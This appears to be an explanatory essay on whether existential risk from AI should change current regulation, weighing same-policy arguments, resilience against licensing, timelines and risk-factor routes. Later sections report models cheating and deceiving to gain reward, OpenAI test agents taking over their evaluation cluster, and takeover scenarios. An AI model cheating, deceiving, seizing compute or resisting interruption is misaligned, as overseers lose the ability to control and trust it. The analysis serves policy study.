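# Existential risk and present-day AI regulation: does the long-term concern change what governments should do now?

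## What the disagreement is about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for instance if people permanently lose control of powerful systems. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, loss of jobs and harm to users. Since at least 2016, researchers and officials have disagreed about whether existential risk should affect the AI rules governments write now. Some hold that existential risk, real or not, has little bearing on today's rules. Others hold that it already matters because the effects of today's rules will be hard to reverse.

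The two sides disagree about whether the risk of extinction from AI is relevant to current policy, that is, whether taking it seriously changes which option is best. This is a separate question from whether AI could cause extinction. A person can think the danger is real and still think it makes no difference to a bill now before a legislature.

A builder on a flood plain must choose between an ordinary ground floor and one raised by a metre. Raising the floor costs £20,000. A flood would do £200,000 of damage to the ordinary house and none to the raised one, so raising the floor pays if the chance of a flood over the life of the house is above 10 per cent. A new forecast that raises the chance from 2 to 5 per cent is bad news but should not change the builder's decision, whereas one that raises it from 5 to 15 per cent should. Even an accurate and alarming forecast is irrelevant if the insurer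 demands a raised floor anyway, or if the builder can raise the house later at the same price.

A precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, where p is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of disaster, L is the loss and C is the cost. If L is very large, a precaution can be worth taking even when p is very small. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) attributed roughly this reasoning to many people who worry about advanced AI, who think it deserves attention if it has any chance at all of killing everyone, even if it is centuries away. However, a builder deciding whether to protect a house against floods can use flood records to estimate p, and no comparable record exists for the loss of control over AI.

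The relevance of the long-term concern also depends on which decision a government is making. The possibility of losing control of AI might change the best rule for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, but not the best rule for software that sorts job applications.

### What "long-term" mixes together

Participants often call existential risk a "long-term" concern and present harms "near-term" ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that this pair of words runs together four dimensions, each of them a matter of degree:

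- capabilities, or how advanced the AI must be before the problem arises;
- impacts, or how far into the future the effects fall;
- certainty, or how well anyone understands those effects;
- extremity, or how large the effects are.

Even careful writers mix definitions based on date with definitions based on capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2017 guide in which the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

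The dimensions do not always align in practice, because an ordinary algorithm already in use can have effects that last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current systems perpetuate could make inequality irreversible, and what the longer-run consequences will be as data-hungry applications change norms about privacy.

A 2016 dispute shows that how soon a risk might arrive is a separate question from how extreme it would be. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that superhuman AI was not an existential threat, because experts did not expect it soon. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it was a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed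 about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem so early, and that the focus on dates obscured this.

The labels also imply judgments about the people they describe. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out that "near-term" can make people who work on bias sound short-sighted, although bias will persist for the foreseeable future. They add that "long-term" flatters people who worry about control, although failures of control may do serious damage within a decade.

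The four dimensions have different implications for a legislator. If the risk is distant, there is reason to wait. If it is uncertain, there is reason to doubt that a regulator has anything firm to act on. But if the harm could be extreme, there is reason to act on weaker evidence than usual. The level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous determines which models a rule has to cover.

### The two communities

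Baum called the two camps "futurists" and "presentists" and traced the futurists back to the early days of the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that could improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. After early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to systems built for particular tasks, and some came to see talk of anything more ambitious as a threat to their respectability. Bostrom's book and the success of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, revived the older worry. In the backlash that followed, Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that the hand-wringing over superintelligence was a distraction from discrimination already built into machine-learning systems.

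The camps drew on different disciplines. According to Bristow and colleagues, work on present harms grew out of research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. The community around extreme risks has roots in control theory, and many of its members came to AI because they wanted to reduce existential risk. Its thinking drew heavily on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the interests of future generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone described the AI Now Institute in New York as firmly focused on current systems and their immediate effects, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, as working mostly on the long-term impacts of AI at every level of capability.

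Bristow and colleagues warn that such portraits are partly caricature and that many researchers fit neither, but they do find real differences. People who worry about extreme risks generally think continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while people who study present harms tend to think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. The first group also takes a mainly utilitarian view that includes future people, whereas the second gives priority to those who already carry most of society's burdens. The disagreement became more public in 2023, when one group of researchers objected that an open letter calling for a pause in AI training ignored harms the industry was already causing. Yet the two communities support many of the same policy proposals, and both seem to assume that flaws built into the technology today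 will be harder to remove later.

Some researchers tried early on to reconcile the two camps. Baum wanted everyone who cared about AI's effects on society to unite against those who pursued AI only for its intellectual interest. He suggested working on social norms among AI researchers, techniques for making any AI system more beneficial, and policy that would improve both near-term and long-term AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons without resolving those differences.

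Baum observed that when one activity serves both camps, they don't need to have the debate, because either position leads to the same prescriptions. In such cases, existential risk is by definition irrelevant to policy. The people who proposed these truces therefore relied on the same premise as those who wanted to set the extreme risk aside.

### How far off

In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), a White House body, the Committee on Technology of the National Science and Technology Council, judged that worries about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. It put AI with a person's full range of cognitive abilities at least decades away, and called this the consensus of private-sector experts. A footnote gave a wider range of expert opinion, from 2030 to centuries away. The committee also cited a survey, reproduced in MIRI's *White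 House submissions and report on AI safety*, in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the control of advanced AI.) In an interview with *Wired*, President Obama spoke loosely of 30 or 50 years.

Forecasts made in 2026 range from a few months away to well past the middle of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's answers at the slower end. Its standard is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such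 a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047.

The panel's 2050 date assumes that the system arrives this century at all. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't, the implied probability of arrival is about 40 per cent by 2050 and about 20 per cent by 2039, though these figures are rough because they come from multiplying medians. The central date is no earlier than in the survey of researchers that the White House committee had cited, although the definitions and respondents differ too much for a strict comparison. The main change since 2016 is that people take the early dates more seriously.

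The panel may also be underestimating how fast AI is improving. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its members forecast how long a software task the best model would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of these tasks by the hours they take a skilled human. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

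By November some observers expected advanced AI much sooner than they had before. Early in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, mainly because it had gone so quickly from failing school competitions to solving famous open problems in mathematics. Patel reasoned that the persistent search that worked in mathematics suits AI research even better, because laboratories care much more about whether a method works than about why.

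*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November, includes two forecasts of whether AI will speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 20 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both thought either estimate serious enough that society needs a workable plan, but they disagreed about a pause, for which Erdil thought it was too early.

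In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it was making good progress towards its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is weak evidence of when it will succeed, and an automated researcher under human supervision is narrower than the system the forecasting panel had in mind. Some measurement does support the target. In November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 per cent in March, though people were still central to the work.

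With dates like these being forecast, some prominent sceptics no longer rely on the argument that advanced AI is far off. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argues that AI's effects will resemble those of earlier technologies, but he has allowed an exception for a future break such as AI that improves itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects superhuman engineering from AI within a few years but doubts that it will make the models dramatically different in nature. Erdil objects that the evidence for runaway self-improvement is too thin to justify high confidence. For these participants, the dispute is now about how uncertain and how extreme the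 changes from AI will be. Timing still matters for anyone who accepts the panel's date of 2050, and how much it matters depends on how long today's laws will last.

### The arguments

Six arguments bear on whether an extreme and uncertain risk should change a decision made now.

- The same-policies argument holds that governments should adopt nearly the same measures whether or not the extreme risk is real.
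- A more hopeful argument holds that work on present harms builds the skills, institutions and safeguards that would also reduce the extreme risks.
- Some critics argue that nobody knows enough about the probability or the mechanism of an AI catastrophe for a regulator to base a rule on it.
- According to the distraction hypothesis, attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources that go to present harms.
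- The argument from policy persistence holds that a choice made now can change which policies are in force decades later, so that even a distant danger bears on it.
- The case for waiting holds that governments gain by keeping their choices open until they know more, and its opponents answer that by then some of those choices may be gone.

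## The argument that the same policies are right either way

In October 2016, the White House committee that wrote *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* judged that fears of superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the right federal policies for the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not those fears were justified.

If the same policies are right whether or not AI poses an existential risk, governments can choose them without forecasting that risk. But the probability of disaster matters when an important measure would be right only if the danger is real.

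### The committee's premises

The first premise was the committee's view that human-level AI, which it called general AI, was far off. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser John Holdren and the chief technology officer Megan Smith called it very unlikely within 20 years. The committee argued on technical grounds that the AI of 2016 was narrow. Each application seemed to need its own methods, and researchers had made little headway despite decades of trying to broaden narrow systems into general ones. The committee also noted that the field had a record of excessive optimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

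That technical case is much weaker now than when it was made. The committee had asked researchers what signs would show that general AI was approaching, and MIRI reproduced their answers. The researchers named success at broader and less structured tasks, a single method replacing many separate ones, and progress on problems such as transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. A single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems, which covers much of what they described.

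The committee also assumed that change would be slow enough to notice. It thought it far from certain that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better successors, was likely or even possible, and it said machine intelligence might keep rising gradually after passing the human level. Obama similarly told *Wired* that if general AI approached over several decades, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. If this assumption is wrong, a government could adopt the right policy for today and have no time to replace it.

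The conclusion depends most on a third premise, that the right near-term policies are the same either way, and the committee never tested it measure by measure. Its recommendations included adapting existing safety rules for products such as cars and drones, monitoring progress in AI at home and abroad, and funding research. Somebody terrified of superintelligence could support all of these, but the committee did not ask whether that person would also want measures that a sceptic would reject.

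Finally, the committee held that the best way to build capacity to deal with speculative risks was to attack present ones, such as failures of security, privacy and safety, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Whether work on present harms builds that capacity is a separate empirical question. The research funding is probably much of the reason the committee included "almost" in its claim, because someone certain that the fears were baseless would have had the least reason to pay for it.

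In 2016 this satisfied many of the people who held the fears. MIRI called the result very promising and singled out the recommendation on research. In a submission to the White House, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had asked for work on four technical problems, including how to supervise a system when feedback is sparse and how to stop it from resisting interruption. Andrew Critch of MIRI had asked for AI scientists to learn the habits of security engineers, who look for ways a system might fail. These were modest requests that a sceptic could grant. The same-policies argument was therefore nearly true of what worried people were asking for then, but ten years later some of them are asking for a halt to AI research and development.

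### Agreement without a shared reason

The committee claimed that nearly all the right policies are the same either way. Stix and Maas claimed more modestly that some are, and that the two camps should look for them. They argued that an incompletely theorized agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their precedents is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters did not have to agree on why people have rights.

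They suggested four areas where people worried about present harms and people worried about extreme risks could support the same measures:

- norms of caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse;
- international regulation of military AI;
- protection of public debate against AI-generated disinformation;
- limits on opaque systems that shape what citizens see and believe.

For example, one camp objects to commercial surveillance and manipulation today, while the other fears that a future generation could use such tools to lock in its own values indefinitely.

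Stix and Maas also had a political reason for wanting a united front. They argued that policymakers who see experts quarrel start to treat them as interest groups. In nanotechnology, a public dispute in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley turned into a caricature of the field. By contrast, scientists who agreed in opposing anti-ballistic missile systems helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. These few cases were chosen to illustrate the point, so they are weak evidence that unity produces influence, but they make it plausible.

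Stix and Maas acknowledged the drawbacks. An agreement that leaves out the reasons for a policy may break down when AI changes, and nobody will know in advance where. It can cut short a debate that would have led both camps to a better policy. It can also end up as principles such as "responsible AI development", which commit nobody to anything.

In 2021 they listed more caution about releasing research as one of four areas where they expected both camps to agree. By 2025 the two camps wanted opposite policies on the open release of powerful models, which had become one of their clearest disagreements.

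### The 2025 joint essay

Two widely read works published in April 2025 described opposite futures. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project, companies race to build superintelligence, and the race ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. They expected it to transform society over decades, with people and institutions in control.

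In July, Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they failed to find any. Carlini then brought the two teams together and drafted what became Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025. Both teams endorsed the following measures:

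- Developers of frontier models should have to disclose their safety measures, and should explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should evaluate models during training and at the end of it.
- Governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers and give independent safety researchers a legal safe harbour.
- Governments should build the technical expertise to track the industry, and can help to evaluate models, especially where national security is at stake.
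- Nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Governments should look out for a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company's AI improves itself rapidly and outsiders know nothing about it.

They also agreed that alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, remains unsolved, and that developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned. This agreement is a much better basis for a same-policies argument than the committee's unsupported assertion, because the measures are specific and each team endorsed them knowing how sharply the other disagreed about the future.

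The remaining disputes concern what the essay calls "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, only faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. They also think safeguards around an AI system can manage its effects even if its alignment is imperfect. The *AI 2027* team accepts this for weaker systems but expects such safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

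Both teams accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI deployed within a decade would not be a normal technology. Their agreement about policy therefore covers only the years before strong AGI, when their accounts of AI are similar.

All of them expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science independently. That forecast already looked wrong by the autumn of 2026, when AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics. Kokotajlo had also moved his own forecast earlier by then. The measures on the list remain sensible, but there may be fewer quiet years than expected in which to agree on them.

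Other analysts have continued to look for policies that make sense despite disagreement. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends measures to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Fist and Khan's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) argues that some preparatory action is warranted despite substantial uncertainty about how much automated research will accelerate AI.

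"Low regret" is a weaker test than the committee's. A low-regret measure may be a mistake in one of the two worlds, provided the mistake does little harm. The raised ground floor in the flood example is low-regret at £500 but not at £20,000. So a government that uses this test accepts that the best policy differs slightly between the two worlds, and has to weigh how much it would lose by being wrong.

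Agreement among analysts has not been enough to produce law. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and safe harbours.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think some of the right policies differ between the two worlds. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a dilemma for governments, since a defence against one danger can make another worse. Someone who fears an uncontrollable superintelligence has reason to keep powerful AI in a few hands, where governments can watch it. But if the worry is what people will do with AI, from terrorism to the exploitation of workers, there is reason to spread it widely, so that nobody gains too much power and defenders have good tools. They think compromise on such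 measures is unlikely to work.

They call the restrictive approach nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models. Examples are export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, whatever its source.

Most of the resilience measures in "AI as Normal Technology" are what the paper calls "no regret" policies, such as protecting the free press, increasing technical expertise in government, building early-warning systems, and requiring companies to report serious incidents. The paper also lists measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control, such as promoting competition through open model releases and dividing oversight between several regulators.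 It recommends cautiously pursuing even these, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently.

Kapoor and Narayanan object to nonproliferation because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and falling costs let more people use it, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable bottleneck for AI, and in their May 2026 essay they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions can delay the spread of capable models by only months, they argue, governments should use that time to strengthen their defences.

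Restrictions can also create weaknesses. If thousands of applications rely on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, as happened in the 2000s when computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. A country that has counted on keeping a capability secret may have no other defence when somebody leaks it.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence for resilience mainly from computer security. For years, freely available tools have found software flaws far faster than any unaided person could. Attackers could use these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools to find and fix flaws first. The transition was rough, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping and search sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to face real danger from AI-assisted attacks. For biological weapons, they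 propose checks on the later steps an attacker needs, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that AI's social effects are hard to predict. In their view, the AI manipulation of elections that many people forecast has not happened, while few people foresaw the psychological harm that flattering chatbots can do. This unpredictability is a reason to favour resilience, which helps even when governments have prepared for the wrong harms.

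### What drastic measures would cost

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They expect a normal AI to cause the same harms as earlier technologies under capitalism, above all inequality and concentrated power. Licensing rules that only a few large firms could meet would increase both. They would also give governments continuing authority over what people may build, publish and research, and later technologies might prompt demands for more.

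The main historical evidence is the American attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s. The government restricted exports, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Encryption later became the foundation of online banking and commerce, so the restrictions would have been expensive if they had lasted. The episode is good evidence that governments overreach when a new technology alarms them. But courts and the executive eventually removed the restrictions, so it is poor evidence that governments cannot reverse course. Nobody has measured what comparable restrictions on AI would cost.

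There is also a problem with how Narayanan and Kapoor choose between the two approaches. They want policies to be robust, meaning that they help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They reject nonproliferation partly because it fails this test. Yet by their own account open model releases fail it too, since they could release an uncontrollable superintelligence, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

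Their deciding principle is that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A ban on open models restricts freedom, whereas allowing their release does not. This is a serious argument, but people who accept it are deciding which mistake they would rather make instead of choosing the policy that works in both worlds.

### If AI far outstrips people

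The main objection to the case for resilience is that it assumes opponents of roughly human ability. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* team, predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement and become so capable that judgments about what it cannot do will be irrelevant. The paper also rejects the ideas that control without alignment is sufficient and that governments can set a risk aside because it is speculative.

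Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gives a more detailed version of this reply in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster. He expects them to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, robotics and new weapons. If he is right, better patching and DNA screening would each block one route of attack by an opponent that could try all of them at once.

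Resilience also depends on recovery. Hospitals and software companies improved their defences because they survived earlier attacks and learned from them. An attack that caused human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, so defences against such an attack have to work the first time.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders will have powerful AI as well. That helps if the defenders' AI is trustworthy. Christiano doubts it would be, because current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and deceive to get them. When developers penalise cheating, he says, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

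AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim at complete control. The incident counts against the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide that AI's risks arise when people deploy it and not while they develop it, because these agents were still being tested. But it supports their demand for stronger computer security, and it is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave. Christiano also estimates that unrestrained development would carry about an even chance of an AI takeover, but this is his personal judgment.

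The two sides disagree more about how soon AI will transform society than about what a rapid transformation would mean for policy. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview that if AI were going to transform society within a year or two, the normal tools of policy would be too slow to help. He expects the change to take decades, so he thinks those tools can work, provided governments learn to use them faster. He and Kapoor also deny that greater capability automatically brings greater power, since people decide what a system may control. This is their largest disagreement with *AI 2027*, and no experiment with today's models can settle it.

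### Positions in late 2026

In September 2026 Narayanan moved somewhat closer to the other camp. He still saw no sign of an intelligence explosion in Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI now does, because completing tasks is different from running a whole research process. People remain a bottleneck in that process, and he considers that bottleneck essential to keeping control. But he allowed that AI that improves itself without any human involvement could break that control. He suggested that this kind of self-improvement is a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds, which trigger legal duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

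A rule against closing the loop would be precautionary, because it would restrict companies before anyone had shown harm. Four months earlier, he and Kapoor had listed this as one of the marks of "extraordinary" intervention, which they did not rule out but said needs stronger justification. The note matters because a leading advocate of treating AI as normal now names a measure whose main purpose is to prevent a loss of control.

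The other camp has asked for more. On 1 December, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He would stop well before the final step of automation, which is the step Narayanan would regulate.

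The dilemma that Narayanan and Kapoor described has become less severe on one point. They assumed that defending against superintelligence requires central control and a concentration of power. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, but its plan also makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders (AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* website). People who fear superintelligence therefore don't have to support limiting AI development to a few licensed firms. But governments would still decide how fast the technology may advance, and people who think AI is a normal technology would have to accept the delay and get nothing in return.

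### Six measures in two worlds

The table below applies these arguments to six measures in two possible worlds. In the first, AI remains a normal technology, and in the second it becomes far more capable than people within a few decades. The last column shows in which of these worlds each measure does more good than harm.

| Measure | AI stays normal | AI far outstrips people | Good in |
|---|---|---|---|
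| Transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection | Exposes faults and misconduct | Gives outsiders warning of dangerous progress | Both |
| Technical expertise in government | Improves ordinary regulation | Lets officials recognise the danger and respond | Both |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | Prevents accidents | Removes an easy route to power, while people can enforce it | Both |
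| Stronger cyber and biological defences | Protect against human attackers | Help at first, but may fail later | Both |
| Open release of the most powerful models | Spreads power and helps defenders | Puts dangerous systems beyond recall | First only |
| Licences that limit who may build powerful models | Entrench large firms and delay benefits | Make it easier to monitor and stop dangerous projects | Second only |

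The first four rows support the same-policies argument, and some of the measures in them may be politically feasible. Legislators can vote for whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reporting without having a view on superintelligence. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, saw signs of large majorities in both parties for these two measures.

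Legislators who support the same measure may still disagree about how far it should go. Suppose a basic audit of a frontier model costs £2 million and prevents £5 million of ordinary damage, so it is worth requiring with or without a risk of catastrophe. A deeper audit costs another £20 million and prevents another £3 million of ordinary damage. Only the risk of a catastrophe could justify the deeper audit, so two legislators who both support auditing may want very different laws if they judge that risk differently.

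In the last two rows the probability of the second world matters again. Suppose licensing would do society 10 units of net harm if AI stays normal and 100 units of net good if it does not. If p is the probability of the second world, licensing is worthwhile when 100p is greater than 10(1 − p), or when p is above 1/11 (about 9 per cent). A legislator should therefore vote against licensing if they put p at 2 per cent and for it if they put p at 20 per cent. These figures are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the real ones. But a legislator who refuses to estimate them still has to vote, and either vote is the better choice in only one of the two worlds.

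The committee's argument is still a reason to pass the measures in the first four rows now, without waiting for the experts to agree. It also holds almost completely for most uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, where neither camp has proposed a rule whose merits depend on the chance of extinction. It fails for open releases, licences and limits on the pace of development, where existential risk is relevant to policy.

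## Whether work on present harms also reduces the extreme risks

Some people think present harms and existential risk share causes, so a government that tackles disinformation, surveillance or discrimination also makes extinction or collapse less likely. This is a stronger claim than saying that both camps can support the same measures. If they are right, even a minister who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would reduce the extreme risk by tackling present harms.

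Work on present harms could reduce the extreme risks in two ways, either of which could be true without the other. Present harms might be early steps towards a catastrophe, so that preventing them stops the later ones. Or dealing with present harms might give governments skills and institutions that they could later use against something worse.

### AI as an existential risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for a state of affairs that may not threaten humanity's future by itself, but makes an existential catastrophe likelier or weakens the response to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, proposed that AI is already such a factor and would remain one even if nobody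 ever built human-level AI. They described four main routes:

- **Relations between states.** Rivalry over AI could become an arms race. That would make war likelier, draw money and attention away from other dangers, and tempt developers to skimp on safety. AI-assisted cyberattacks add to the tension.
- **Information.** The systems that choose what people see online can spread false and divisive material, which makes it harder for a society to agree on how to handle a pandemic or climate change.
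- **Corporate power.** Large technology companies can resist the laws meant to restrain them. In 2021, when Australia proposed making platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.
- **Surveillance.** Cheap automated monitoring could help a repressive government make its rule permanent. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a worldwide regime of this kind, even if everyone survives.

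They also mention two more direct effects, the use of AI to design pathogens and the carbon emissions from training large models.

The evidence is much better for the start of each route than for the end. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a survey by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who found AI surveillance in every major region and in both democracies and autocracies. That shows the technology has spread, but not that it can make a government impossible to remove. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suspect that rivalry between states matters most, because it bears on five of the six sources of existential risk they consider, while surveillance bears on one. They admit that this is speculative, since counting the connections doesn't measure how strong each one is.

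The causal chain from social media to a catastrophic pandemic has five links. The first, which is well documented, is that social media companies earn their money from advertising and train their recommender systems to keep people engaged.

Next, those systems favour emotionally charged material, some of it false. There is good evidence that people can exploit this. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's feed to gather large groups of like-minded users and gradually prepare them for disinformation. It is harder to say how much false belief the algorithms cause beyond what would have spread anyway.

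The third link is that false beliefs lead people to refuse vaccines, masks or quarantine. Conspiracy theories about vaccines circulated on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic, but their popularity does not measure how many people refused a vaccine because of them. The fourth link, that widespread refusal makes a pandemic deadlier, is plausible because quarantine and mass vaccination depend on public cooperation.

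The last step in the chain, from a pandemic that society would otherwise have contained to extinction or permanent collapse, is conjecture. COVID-19 came nowhere near either outcome, despite widespread misinformation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in such a chain needs its own evidence. People live in scattered places and varied circumstances, and some adapt even to severe disruption, so anyone arguing that extinction would follow has to explain why survival and recovery would fail everywhere.

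Even if every link holds, the effect may be small. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance this century of a pandemic that would end civilisation if the response failed, and a 10 per cent chance that it would fail. The existential risk is then 0.1 per cent. If misinformation spread by AI raises the chance of failure to 12 per cent, the risk becomes 0.12 per cent, so getting rid of all that misinformation would lower it by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. Ord put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next century at 1 in 10. On his estimate, a measure that cut that risk by a hundredth, from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, would reduce existential risk by five times as much.

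A legislator should therefore judge a rule on recommender systems mostly by the harm it prevents now. The routes Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe also cannot establish whether current AI raises existential risk on balance, because they deliberately said little about how AI might help people deal with pandemics and other dangers.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly start from known catastrophes and ask how AI could make them more likely. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, suggests that ordinary AI harms could themselves add up to a catastrophe.

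She calls the conventional fear decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the best-known thought experiment, a system whose goal is to make paperclips seizes the world's resources and gets rid of the people who might switch it off. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

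Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments of every kind watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. After years of disinformation, they are unwilling to trust anyone who tries to restore order. Countries absorbed in their own crises cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

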